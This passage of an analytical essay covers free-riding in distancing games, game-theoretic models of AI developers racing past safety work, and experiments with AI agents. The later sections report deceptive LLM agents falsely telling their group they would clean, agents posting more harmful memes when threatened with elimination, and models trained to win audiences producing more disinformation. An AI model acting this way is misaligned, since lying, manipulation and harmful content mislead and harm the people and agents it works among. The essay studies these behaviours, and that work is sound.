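Half of the groups played on a different network, in which one central player was connected to the other four, who were not connected to each other. If the central player distances, nobody can infect anybody else. At the 65% rate, distancing raises this player's own average from 28 to 55, so self-interest is enough reason to do it. The other four then earn 80 each without distancing, 25 more than the central player. The group also does best when only the central player distances. At the 15% rate, the central player would lose 13 points by distancing and save the others about 17 in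 total, so a selfish player would not do it.

This network resembles the pedestrian simulation in that once one well-placed person distances, distancing by the others adds little. But the central player is not yet infected and so can protect itself by distancing, while the walker in the simulation is already infectious and cannot.

Players distanced more than self-interest predicts in every version of the game. Those classified by a separate test as caring about others' payoffs were about 20% more likely to distance than those classified as individualistic. Central players also distanced more than players in the fully connected groups, although both had four contacts.

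Gallo and colleagues later added a fine of 15 points for not distancing in half of the groups. Given the payoffs above, this fine would lead selfish players in the fully connected groups to exactly the best number of distancers, which is two at the lower rate of contagion and four at the higher. Across all versions, the fine increased distancing by about 8%. The remaining groups watched a three-minute video about the harm to others, which increased distancing by about 2%.

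The players never learned what the others in their group had chosen or what had happened to them. The experiment therefore can't show whether people stop distancing when they see others doing it, which is what free-riding on rising adoption would look like.

A later experiment suggests that experience can matter as much as payoffs. In *Experience of the COVID-19 pandemic in Wuhan leads to a lasting increase* (Barak, Gallo and colleagues, 2022), 415 people in China played the game at the 65% rate, about half a year after the lockdown in Hubei province. Selfish players would distance 60% of the time in fully connected groups and 20% of the time in groups with a central player, a difference of 40 percentage points. Outside Hubei the difference was 11 points. Among Hubei residents it was about 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance, and they were 8.5 points more likely to distance overall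 than the other participants. The study could not separate the effect of the strict lockdown from that of the severe outbreak, since Hubei had both.

### A distancing game with no free-riding

Self-interest does not always produce too little distancing. Olson and Reluga (2026), in *Social Distancing Equilibria in Games under Conventional SI Dynamics*, analysed an epidemic in which people who catch the disease stay infectious forever and a vaccine ends all risk on a known date. Until then, uninfected people can spend money to reduce their risk, and enough spending removes it entirely. In the only equilibrium, everyone lives normally until infections reach a certain level, and then all uninfected people isolate completely until the vaccine arrives. Olson and Reluga proved that, among strategies that switch once from no distancing to full distancing, the switching time that is best for each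 person is also best for the population.

One of their examples starts with 2% of the population infected. The unit of time is roughly how long infections take to grow 2.7-fold early in the outbreak. The vaccine arrives after six units, and complete protection costs a sixth of an infection per unit. In equilibrium, uninfected people isolate after about 3.1 units, when 32% of the population has the disease. Their formulas give these expected losses for someone who is uninfected at the start, measured in infections:

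| What the person does | What everyone else does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never isolates | Never isolates | 0.89 |
| Never isolates | Isolates from 3.1 units on | 0.72 |
| Isolates from 3.1 units on | Isolates from 3.1 units on | 0.64 |

Everyone else's isolation cuts the expected loss of someone who never isolates from 0.89 to 0.72. But that person still does about 0.08 worse than those who isolate, so a selfish person isolates.

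This result depends on no one recovering in the model. Isolation stops the number of infected people from growing but cannot reduce it, so 32% of the population remains infectious until the vaccine arrives. The risk to someone who doesn't isolate therefore never falls below the level at which isolating became worthwhile. In Gallo and colleagues' game, by contrast, each additional person who distances makes it safer not to, until people do better by not distancing.

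Private and public interests coincide partly because isolation gives complete protection. Someone who has isolated completely is unaffected by what other people do, so it does that person no harm if everyone else isolates slightly later than planned. At the equilibrium, a small change in other people's timing therefore makes no individual better or worse off. If isolation let some infections through, isolated people would still benefit from each other's isolation, and each would have a reason to do less than the population needs.

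The model also assumes that people know whether they have the disease and stop taking precautions as soon as they catch it. Unlike the infectious walker in the pedestrian simulation, nobody in this model has to decide whether to distance for other people's sake. Everyone also faces the same costs.

Olson and Reluga warned that no disease they know of matches all of their assumptions. People stay infected with HIV, for example, but many don't know they have it, and no vaccine will end the risk on a fixed date. People usually know when they have measles or smallpox, and mass vaccination is a traditional response to both, but patients recover or die, so the risk falls as an outbreak passes. Olson and Reluga expect that their results will not fully carry over to these diseases.

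### When the risk rises and falls

If distancing brings infections down, people may stop distancing, and infections can return. In *Impact of opinion dynamics on recurrent pandemic waves*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) simulated Australia's 25.4 million people during three waves of COVID-19 between December 2021 and June 2022. A quarter of the simulated people always distanced and a quarter never did. The rest decided according to recent case numbers and, in some versions, the opinions of people in their households and workplaces. The simulation did not produce the repeated waves when adoption was fixed at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, but it could when adoption responded to perceived risk.

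In earlier work with the same simulation, the team estimated that distancing rose from 30% of the population to 70% as the first wave neared its peak, fell to between 50% and 60% during the second wave, and returned to 30% around the third. The team chose these levels to make the simulated case numbers fit the real ones, rather than observing behaviour directly. It attributed the decline to weariness with the pandemic, but some of the decline may have been free-riding on the lower risk that other people's distancing had produced, and the two explanations cannot be distinguished from case numbers.

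Governments, like individuals, can be tempted to free-ride. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Hierarchical Epidemic Control*, Jia, Mate and colleagues (2022) modelled a national government, states and counties that each weigh infections against the cost of restrictions. Because people travel, a county with lenient rules can benefit from a stricter neighbour while spreading infections to it. States and counties also incur a penalty for departing from the policy set by the government above them. Whether free-riding appeared depended on factors such as initial infection rates, the amount of travel and the weight of the penalties. Letting states and counties set their own policies generally raised the combined cost of infections and restrictions, but in a narrow range of cases it worked better than a single national policy, which cannot be stricter where infections are more common.

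## Applying the calculation to AI developers in a race

Companies that develop AI compete with each other, unlike the people in the distancing studies. Someone who ignored distancing took nothing from those who practised it. But if a safety protocol requires developers to finish testing a model before releasing it, a developer that skips the tests may reach the market first, and its gain then comes partly from being faster than those that comply.

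### How the race works

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled two developers racing to dominate some field of AI. Reaching that goal takes W rounds of work at normal speed. In each round, a developer chooses how to work:

- Safe work costs c and completes one round's worth of progress.
- Unsafe work costs nothing and completes s rounds' worth, where s is greater than 1.

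The developers also sell products along the way. This market is worth b per round, and they split it in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize B, or half of it in a tie. But a developer that worked unsafely throughout has a probability p_r of a setback that wipes out everything it earned. The probability is proportionally lower if it worked unsafely only some of the time. (The full model also includes a chance of getting caught, which the calculations below leave out.)

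Here a complier works safely in every round, and an abstainer never does. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, give their average earnings per round:

| | Against a complier | Against an abstainer |
|---|---|---|
| A complier earns | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| An abstainer earns | (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) | (1 − p_r) × (sB/(2W) + b/2) |

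An abstainer finishes in W/s rounds, so its prize per round is s times as large as it would be at normal speed.

The usual example sets c at 1, b at 4, s at 1.5, W at 100 and B at 10,000. Two compliers then earn 51 each per round, nearly all of it from the prize. A complier racing an abstainer never wins and earns 0.6. If the risk p_r is 0.6, an abstainer earns about 61 against a complier and 31 against another abstainer. Each developer therefore does better by abstaining whatever its rival does, so both abstain and earn about 31 each instead of the 51 they would earn by complying.

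In this race, a developer's safety work protects only that developer from setbacks, so it is not a public good. An abstainer benefits because compliers are slower. The model therefore covers the business an abstainer can take from compliers, but not free-riding in the strict sense, where the abstainer would benefit from their safety work.

### The two thresholds

When the prize is much larger than the income from the market, two values of p_r divide the possible races into three kinds. Two compliers earn more than two abstainers if:

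p_r > 1 − 1/s

To find out which behaviour would spread, Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy others who earn more. Complying tends to win out if it pays better against a rival that is equally likely to comply or abstain, which requires:

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s at 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, developers earn more when they all skip safety, and skipping it spreads. Above 0.78, they earn more when they all comply, and complying spreads. Between the thresholds, they would earn more if they all complied, but skipping safety spreads anyway. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and argue that regulation is useful only there.

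That advice depends on defining "better" as a higher average payoff for the developers, which gives no weight to harm to customers or the public. The lower threshold also depends on measuring earnings per round, so an unsafe developer's prize counts 1.5 times as much because it finishes early. This makes sense if the developer can move straight on to another race. If only the total prize from a single race counted, s would drop out of both formulas. The lower threshold would fall to zero, so skipping safety would not be better for both developers at any level of risk. The upper threshold would be 0.67.

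Some developers might comply at first and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. This strategy changes neither threshold in a short race, because the abstainer is ahead after one round and stays ahead.

It matters more in a long race, where the prize is too distant to affect the result. With the same market and no chance of getting caught, two compliers earn more than two abstainers when p_r is above 0.5, but the copying strategy tends to beat abstaining once p_r reaches 0.25. Between these values, safe work spreads even though developers would earn more by working unsafely. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in this case, but that conclusion again ignores harm to anyone outside the race.

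### How the lead changes as more developers comply

Suppose developers from a large population meet at random in two-way races, and a share x of them comply. Let q be (1 − p_r) × s, the abstainer's speed advantage reduced by its risk of losing everything. Counting only the prize, the average payoffs per round are:

- Complier: B/(2W) × x
- Abstainer: B/(2W) × q × (1 + x)

The abstainer's lead is the difference:

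B/(2W) × [q + x(q − 1)]

As more developers comply, the lead shrinks if q is below 1 and grows if q is above 1. At the lower threshold, p_r = 1 − 1/s, q equals 1. So in every race where developers would be better off if they all complied, q is below 1 and the lead shrinks as compliance spreads.

| Risk p_r | q | Lead when almost nobody complies | Lead when half comply | Lead when almost everyone complies | When complying pays |
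|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 60 | 65 | 70 | Never |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 30 | 20 | 10 | Never |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 22.5 | 8.8 | −5 | Above 82% compliers |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 7.5 | −13.8 | −35 | Above 18% compliers |

At a risk of 0.6, the lead falls by two thirds but never disappears, so developers always do better by abstaining. At 0.7, there is a tipping point at x = 0.45/0.55, or about 82%, which becomes 81% when market income and the cost of safe work are included. The marketplace badge example had a similar pattern.

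At a risk of 0.7, an abstainer's payoff still doubles from 22.5 to 45 as x goes from 0 to 1, because it meets more slow rivals it can beat outright. A complier's payoff rises from 0 to 50 over the same range, because it wins nothing against abstainers and half the prize against other compliers.

A tipping point exists whenever q is below one half, which for s = 1.5 means a risk above 0.67. The tipping point falls to 50% at the upper threshold of 0.78. The dilemma zone therefore contains two problems. At risks between 0.33 and 0.67, a developer gains by not complying even if everyone else does. Between 0.67 and 0.78, compliance would last if a large majority already complied, but it is unlikely to spread from a low level.

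An abstainer's lead over a complier again differs from its gain from switching. At a risk of 0.7, an abstainer racing a complier earns about 46 on average and the complier earns 0.6, a lead of about 45. But the abstainer would have earned 51 by complying, so it earned about 5 less by abstaining.

### A market with ten developers

The way developers share the benefit can reverse the direction in which the lead moves. Suppose ten developers have no prize to race for and simply split a market in proportion to their speeds. If k of them comply, the rule that Han and colleagues use for larger groups gives these shares:

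- Complier: 1/(k + s(10 − k))
- Abstainer: s/(k + s(10 − k))

With s at 1.5, the shares are:

| Compliers | Each complier's share | Each abstainer's share | Abstainer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.5% | 14.3% | 4.8 points |
| 5 | 8.0% | 12.0% | 4.0 points |
| 1 | 6.9% | 10.3% | 3.4 points |

An abstainer always has 1.5 times a complier's share, but its lead in percentage points is largest when everyone else complies. The gain from switching to abstaining also rises with compliance, from 3.1 points for the last remaining complier to 4.3 for the first developer to leave a fully compliant group. All of this gain comes from the other developers' shares, since the market does not grow. If the market were worth 100 per round and safe work cost 2, a lone abstainer would earn 6.8 more per round than each complier after costs, more than three times the cost it saved.

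Adding the prize back makes abstaining more tempting still. A lone abstainer among ten developers wins the whole prize, where a complier in a fully compliant group gets a tenth of it. At a risk of 0.7, where the two-way race had a tipping point, the lone abstainer can expect 45 per round from the prize, compared with 10 if it complied. If groups of ten form at random, its lead over compliers in the population as a whole is proportional to:

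q × (1 + x + x² + … + x⁹) − x⁹

With q at 0.45, the lead grows steadily with x, from 4.5 per round when almost nobody complies to 35 when almost everyone does, with no tipping point. In a fully compliant group of ten, a developer would lose by abstaining only if the risk exceeded about 0.93. The upper threshold rises from 0.78 for two developers to about 0.98 for ten. The falling lead is therefore a feature of two-way races at these levels of risk, so it would be a mistake to apply it to an industry with many competitors.

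### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a short version of the race. Their main analysis covers 338 participants recruited online. Each pair played at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Safe work moved a player forward by one step and unsafe work by 1.5 steps. Unsafe work also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the rival did. The player ahead at the end won 100 points.

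Players who won or tied could then lose everything. Their probability of losing it was the share of rounds in which they had worked unsafely, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the experimental group. Losers kept what they had earned in the rounds.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would work more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. They also predicted that players' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, would influence how often they worked unsafely. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe choices were about equally common in the 60% and 90% groups.

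The rules may help explain the first result, because in a nine-round race against a rival who always works safely, a player can win by cutting corners in just one round. Even when the maximum risk of losing everything is 90%, one unsafe round carries only a 10% risk, and the player can expect about 99 points. Working safely throughout would tie the race and earn 59. Raising the maximum therefore discourages constant unsafe work much more than it discourages a single shortcut.

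Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, so these findings are exploratory. Players were more likely to work unsafely after their rival had done so. Among players who had just worked safely, the odds of working unsafely next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if their rival had just worked unsafely. In another model, which allowed for some pairs being more prone to unsafe work overall, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and chance could account for the difference (p = 0.057).

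The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. After rounds in which both players had worked safely, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe work, but this association was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed models. It did not appear among players who had just worked unsafely.

If people do copy a rival's unsafe work, an abstainer's lead may not last, because its rivals stop complying. The experiment can't establish that people copy, since players influenced each other throughout and nobody assigned a rival's behaviour at random. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same race with language models as players. In the first five rounds, people made unsafe choices 56% of the time, while the rates for the seven models compared with them ranged from 17% to 83%.

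### A disaster that would hit every developer

In Han and colleagues' model of the race, a setback mainly hurts the developer that took the risk. They also tried a version in which an unsafe developer's disaster destroys a safe rival's earnings too. Neither threshold changed in a short race, because a safe developer that has lost the race has almost no earnings to destroy.

Models in which a catastrophe at one developer harms every developer resemble free-riding more closely, because each developer's caution also protects its rivals. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled three AI labs that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. Faster research leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. A faster lab is more likely to win a commercial prize, though it may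 still lose to a slower rival.

In Gan's illustrative scenario, each racing lab uses 50% of its computing power for this research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Gan chose both values as inputs. If all the labs adopted the single pace that is best for them together, each would use 0.06% of its computing power for the research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 6%. If only one lab adopts this pace, the others slow down only to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%.

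Gan's formulas also give each lab's expected earnings. The figures below assume that a surviving lab's business is worth 100 and the prize 300, which is the ratio Gan uses. They also assume that a lone abstainer keeps spending 50% on research.

| Labs at the slow pace | Each complier's expected payoff | Each abstainer's expected payoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 48 | 75% |
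| 1 | 38 | 101 | 57% |
| 2 | 54 | 224 | 39% |
| 3 | 159 | – | 6% |

When one lab slows down, its own expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's more than doubles. The rivals gain because they are more likely to survive and each one's chance of winning the prize rises from 33% to about 49%. The gap in expected payoff between a lab that doesn't comply and one that does grows from 63 with one complier to 170 with two. The gain from quitting also grows, from about 10 for a lone complier to about 65 for a lab that leaves a fully compliant group. No lab has a selfish reason to comply at any level of adoption in this table, although all three would earn over three times as much under a common rule as in the race.

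Gan also separated the two reasons to abstain. If the prize no longer depended on speed but labs still ignored the danger their research poses to the others, the probability of catastrophe would be 12%. If labs took full account of the danger their own research creates but still competed for the prize, it would be 33%. Either motive alone produces much less danger than the two together. Averaged over the order in which the motives are removed, competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Its share falls to 44% in a version where racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe.

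More competitors make matters worse in this model too. If the total danger at a given pace stays the same however many labs there are, two racing labs spend 11% of their computing power on research, while four spend 95%, the most the model allows. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, using a different model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the industry among more firms shifts its total resources towards speed. When the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them.

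Shared danger can also lead selfish developers to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Neither firm faces any danger until the more advanced one exceeds what that knowledge can handle, after which a disaster could end both firms' profits.

The outcome depends on how the danger compares with the extra growth that racing brings. In one example, safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed. If the rate of disaster, in the model's units, is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and restraint are equilibria. Above 1, restraint is still an equilibrium, but a race in which both firms always go at full speed is not, because the leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while.

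Restraint can last in this model because a firm that speeds up cannot keep its lead for long. Its rival can start racing too, and then both face the danger. This threat works less well if a firm can develop an AI model in secret. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if rivals discover a new AI model soon enough. In Gan's model, by contrast, each lab chooses one pace for the whole race, so a lab that slows down cannot threaten to speed up again.

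Analyses also disagree about whether a developer can prevent the disaster by holding back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the shared catastrophe cancels out when a developer compares its options, so even an enormous loss would not deter it. This reasoning is sound if a rival would cause the same catastrophe anyway, but not if one developer's restraint lowers the probability of catastrophe, as in Gan's model, or persuades a rival to slow down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

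Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two countries that can each pause or race towards AI far more capable than people. They assumed that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both countries consider losing control of AI bad enough compared with the benefit of winning safely, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If they consider it less bad, they may both pause, provided they trust each other, or both race. Partial adoption can also be stable, with the leading country pausing because it will probably win anyway and the trailing country racing because it has little chance otherwise. In that case, the country that races may well still finish behind the one that pauses.

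### What the race models leave out

Most of these models assume that safety only slows a developer down. Customers may prefer a developer they trust, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores the effect of trust on the length of the race. In the ten-developer market, an abstainer's advantage would disappear if customers' distrust cut its share per unit of speed by a third, since two thirds of 1.5 is 1. The labs in Gan's model also serve customers, but that income does not affect their choices.

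The models also simplify how safety improves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety knowledge advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, so neither firm can free-ride on the other's safety research. Gan fixes the share of computing power that each lab uses for safety research at 5%. If a complier published its findings, abstainers could use them to become safer without doing the research themselves. The findings would then be a public good in the usual sense, and they might increase the abstainers' lead.

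Many developers would keep earning after losing a race, which weakens the case for assuming that only the prize matters. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence (2026)* criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races and neglecting the social context of AI development. Han and colleagues also note that a distant goal may require several advances, each with its own race. A developer that lost one of these races could still compete in the next, so a complier would lose less by being overtaken once than the model implies.

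## Testing abstainers against compliers in experiments with AI agents

The race models assume a value for what a developer gains by skipping safety work. Experimenters can measure the equivalent gain for AI agents by running the same group many times and changing only how many members follow the protocol. Few experiments do this across a range of compliance levels. Some let the agents choose whether to comply, as people did in the race experiment, which shows how willing the agents are to abstain but not whether they benefit from it. Others compare agents built on different AI models, so an abstainer may do better only because its model is better.

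### How to run the test

For the marketplace of ten shopping agents, the test would have five steps:

1. Build all ten agents on the same AI model, with the same task, tools and instructions, except that compliers must check each claim before posting it and abstainers need not.
2. Run the marketplace with every possible number of compliers, from none to ten.
3. In each run, record what the average complier earns, what the average abstainer earns, what the group earns in total and how many buyers false claims mislead.
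4. Repeat each run with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a simulation's chance events), using the same set of seeds at every share.
5. From these averages, calculate the abstainer's lead and the gain from switching at each share.

The groups with no compliers and with ten compliers have no lead to measure, but the experimenter needs them to calculate the gain from switching. Without the fully compliant group, for example, the experimenter can't calculate what the first agent to leave it would gain.

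Using the same random seeds for every share of compliers keeps luck from looking like an effect of compliance. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) used matched runs like these to compare sets of instructions. Under each set, three AI models were given the same 33 events in the same order, with the same seeds for the chance events.

The ten agents in a marketplace influence each other, so their payoffs in one run count as a single observation. With 30 seeds, the full test takes 330 runs, and halving the margin of error would take four times as many.

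The experimenter also has to assign which agents comply. In their three-agent game, Huynh and colleagues varied the multiplier, the language and the AI model, and repeated each combination ten times, but they let the game determine the share of contributors. If agents stop contributing when the pool is already doing badly, low payoffs may cause abstaining as well as result from it.

Huynh and colleagues told their agents that the game would last ten rounds, and the agents increasingly kept their money as the end approached. An experimenter who wants to study steady behaviour can avoid telling the agents which round will be the last.

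Small groups limit what a test can detect. In one of the two-developer races, the lead turns negative only when more than 82% are compliers. A group of four that contains an abstainer cannot have more than 75% compliers, so it could not show this change. A group of ten could, because it can have 90% compliers and still contain an abstainer.

### A lone deceptive agent among cooperative ones

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) describes a game fairly close to this design. In each round, four agents each choose whether to harvest apples or clean up waste. Harvesters share the round's apples equally, and cleaners get nothing. Waste grows by 8 units a round and each cleaner removes 4, so two cleaners keep it level. The crop shrinks once waste exceeds 15 units, and no apples grow at 100 units. The game lasts 30 rounds, which the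 agents don't know, and simulated slips reverse 10% of their choices.

All the agents ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, and differed only in a short private instruction:

- Benevolent agents care about the others' payoffs as much as their own and do not wish to deceive.
- Deceptive agents care more about their own payoff and may mislead the others if that helps them.
- Neutral agents simply try to earn as much as they can.

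In one version of the game, each agent could also send the whole group a one-sentence message every round. The table shows the average payoffs per round in that version and the leads in both versions. For the leads, benevolent agents count as compliers and the others as abstainers.

| Group | A benevolent agent earns | A deceptive or neutral agent earns | Lead with messages | Lead without messages |
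|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 benevolent, 1 deceptive | 1.38 | 7.13 | 5.75 | 1.62 |
| 1 benevolent, 3 deceptive | 0.79 | 3.32 | 2.53 | 0.78 |
| 3 benevolent, 1 neutral | 2.39 | 1.50 | −0.89 | 2.31 |
| 1 benevolent, 3 neutral | 2.17 | 2.07 | −0.10 | 0.42 |

A deceptive agent's lead roughly doubled as the share of benevolent agents rose from 25% to 75%, with or without messages. This is probably because agents take no apples while they are cleaning, so a harvester surrounded by cleaners shares the crop with fewer others.

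Tirapongprasert and colleagues report the largest lead as 5.43, but their published payoffs give 5.75. The discrepancy changes little, since 5.75 is within their interval for that lead, 4.76 to 6.23. Their other three reported leads match the payoffs to within rounding.

They also ran a group of two benevolent and two deceptive agents, but plotted its payoffs without giving figures. If the lead rose in a straight line, it would be about 4.1 in that group with messages. The missing figures are needed to calculate what a benevolent agent would gain by turning deceptive when three of the four are benevolent.

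By a rough estimate from the published payoffs, an agent probably gains by abstaining both when everyone else cooperates and when nobody else does. No group in the paper's table of mixed groups earned more than 11.50 per round in total. If four benevolent agents matched that total and shared it equally, each would earn about 2.9, and one that turned deceptive would gain more than 4. A lone benevolent agent earning 0.79 would also gain by turning deceptive, unless the group's total then fell by more than 70%.

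### What the messages changed

Messages raised the lone deceptive agent's payoff per round from 3.76 to 7.13, an increase of 3.37. The group's total rose by only 1.09, because the three benevolent agents together earned 2.28 less. About two thirds of the deceptive agent's gain therefore came from the benevolent agents. An experimenter who recorded only the total would have missed their losses and concluded that messages helped the group.

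Deceptive agents used the messages to hide their harvesting. In 43.1% of the rounds when they harvested, they told the group that they would clean. Benevolent agents did this in 0.3% of such rounds, and neutral agents never did. The deceptive agent's companions cleaned more when there were messages, in 71% to 78% of rounds instead of 62% to 63%. At the higher rates, the three companions supply 2.1 to 2.3 cleaners per round, enough to keep waste steady without the fourth agent. At the lower rates, they supply about 1.9, slightly too few.

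Without messages, a lone neutral agent, which was self-interested but didn't lie, led three benevolent agents by 2.31, a larger lead than a deceptive agent had in the same position. With messages, the neutral agent finished 0.89 behind. If this holds for safety protocols, an operator whose agent openly skips a protocol may gain much less than one whose agent falsely claims to follow it.

Agents also gained less from deception when the victim could respond to it directly. Tirapongprasert and colleagues had pairs of agents play a repeated game in which both earned 3 if they cooperated and 1 if neither did, while an agent that exploited a cooperative partner earned 5 and left the partner with nothing. When a deceptive agent played a benevolent one, the deceptive agent averaged 1.63 per round and the benevolent one 1.68. A benevolent agent in the deceptive agent's place would have earned 1.90,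 so switching to deception changed an agent's earnings by −0.27. A partner in this game can stop cooperating with the agent that cheated it, whereas an agent that stops cleaning reduces the crop for the whole group.

The apple game is an imperfect stand-in for a safety protocol. The private instructions shaped the agents' motives but did not determine their actions. Even the cooperative companions of a deceptive agent harvested in 22% to 38% of rounds, so the share of benevolent agents only approximates the share of compliers. Apples also go to waste when too many agents clean and too few harvest. This may be why, in games with messages, groups of benevolent and neutral agents earned less in total than groups with a deceptive member. With most safety protocols, we would not expect an abstainer to benefit the group.

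All the results also come from a single model with 12 billion parameters, far less capable than the best models of late 2026. Stronger models might lie more convincingly, but they might also notice sooner that another agent never cleans. The deceptive agents were explicitly allowed to mislead, so the experiment shows what agents gain from deception, not how often they would choose it unprompted.

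### A market where moderators remove harmful posts

Abstaining can leave an agent worse off if a platform penalises it often enough. In MemeEconomy, agents earn points called karma by choosing an internet meme about a news event and a Reddit community to post it in. Some of the memes are harmful, and may contain slurs, mock people's disabilities or present invented claims about public figures as fact. Agents read in their prompt that edgy or offensive memes have a 30% chance of being removed, with a penalty for removal. In this market, compliers avoid harmful memes and abstainers post them.

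Sakib and colleagues tested ten AI models, first under ordinary conditions and then under "survival pressure". The pressured agents had to reach 50,000 karma instead of 25,000 and were told they would be eliminated if they fell to 10,000. Every model chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by an average of 14.83 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39% to 61%.

The threat of elimination seems to have caused most of this. In the matched runs, adding an elimination rule in calm language raised harmful choices by 9.2 points, though the uncertainty range was wide (1.0 to 17.3). Telling agents to maximise karma aggressively, with no threat of elimination, did not raise harmful choices.

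In a tournament between ten agents, each built on a different model, nine would have finished with more karma if every harmful pick had earned what that agent averaged on popular harmless memes. The top three agents chose harmful memes in 22% to 23% of rounds, and the bottom two in 88% to 92%. The rankings are weak evidence that harmful choices lowered scores, because the models also differ in skill. Comparing each agent's harmful picks with its own harmless ones is more useful, but it assumes that the other agents would have behaved the same way if it had chosen differently.

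The rules of the simulation explain why harm lost money. A meme posted in the right community earns six times its base score, b. If moderators remove a harmful meme, the agent earns nothing for it and loses 4b. With a removal probability of p, a harmful post is worth on average:

(1 − p) × 6b − p × 4b = 6b − 10pb

At 30%, this comes to 3b, half of what a harmless meme with the same base score earns. Harmful memes have somewhat higher base scores, so Sakib and colleagues also compared the best harmful and best harmless meme for each of 98 events:

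| Removal probability | Best harmful meme earns | Best harmless meme earns | Events in which harm pays less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,756 | 5,425 | 70 of 98 |
| 20% | 3,805 | 5,425 | 98 of 98 |
| 30% | 2,854 | 5,425 | 98 of 98 |
| 50% | 951 | 5,425 | 98 of 98 |

In a typical event, harmful memes earn as much as harmless ones only when the removal probability falls to about 9%. The figures also imply that even with no removals, the best harmful meme would earn about 5,700 on average, only 5% more than the best harmless one. Sakib and colleagues chose the 30% removal rate to create a conflict between reward and risk, not to match a real platform. On a site that removed few harmful posts and gave them far more attention, abstainers could earn more than compliers.

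Abstainers also have almost nothing to free-ride on in this market. Other agents' harmless posts do not raise the value of a harmful one the way buyers' trust raises the value of unchecked claims in the shopping marketplace. Agents affect each other's karma mainly by crowding, since two that post in the same community each earn 30% less. Apart from crowding, an abstainer's expected lead is therefore negative whatever the share of compliers.

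The experiment shows that agents may abstain even when doing so earns them less karma. Raising the stated removal probability from 30% to 50% did not reduce harmful choices, although it lowered the average karma for a harmful pick to 504, compared with 3,076 for other picks. A model of self-interested agents would predict far fewer harmful posts.

Sakib and colleagues also found that agents chose harmful memes in 63.3% of rounds after a removal, compared with 34.5% when nothing had been removed in the previous round. They conclude that removal does not deter agents, but this comparison can't establish that. Agents that often post harmful memes have more posts removed, so they account for more of the rounds after a removal, whatever effect removal has on them.

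### Agents trained to win an audience

Competition can make agents less honest even when nobody tells them to deceive. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Two agents wrote competing messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people each picked the one they preferred. The model then learned from the winning messages. In a second version, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

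The results below are for the second version. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had made no difference. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged whether messages contained misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in elections and on social media).

| Model and task | Win rate against the untrained model | False content before training | False content after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
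| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False content became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In the sixth, Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation.

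The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* makes the connection between winning and deceiving look stronger than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The 14.0% is also a relative increase, from 2.28% of sales pitches to 2.60%.

Falsehoods can explain only a small part of the extra wins. After training, 2.60% of Llama's sales pitches misrepresented the product. Even if all of them had won, instead of the usual half, they would have added only 1.3 percentage points to the win rate, which rose by 5.9 points. Unless GPT-4o missed many misrepresentations, most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. A direct test would compare how often false and truthful messages by the same model win.

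The advantage of training seems to carry over to people. When El and Zou asked human participants to choose between product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama models, the participants preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%).

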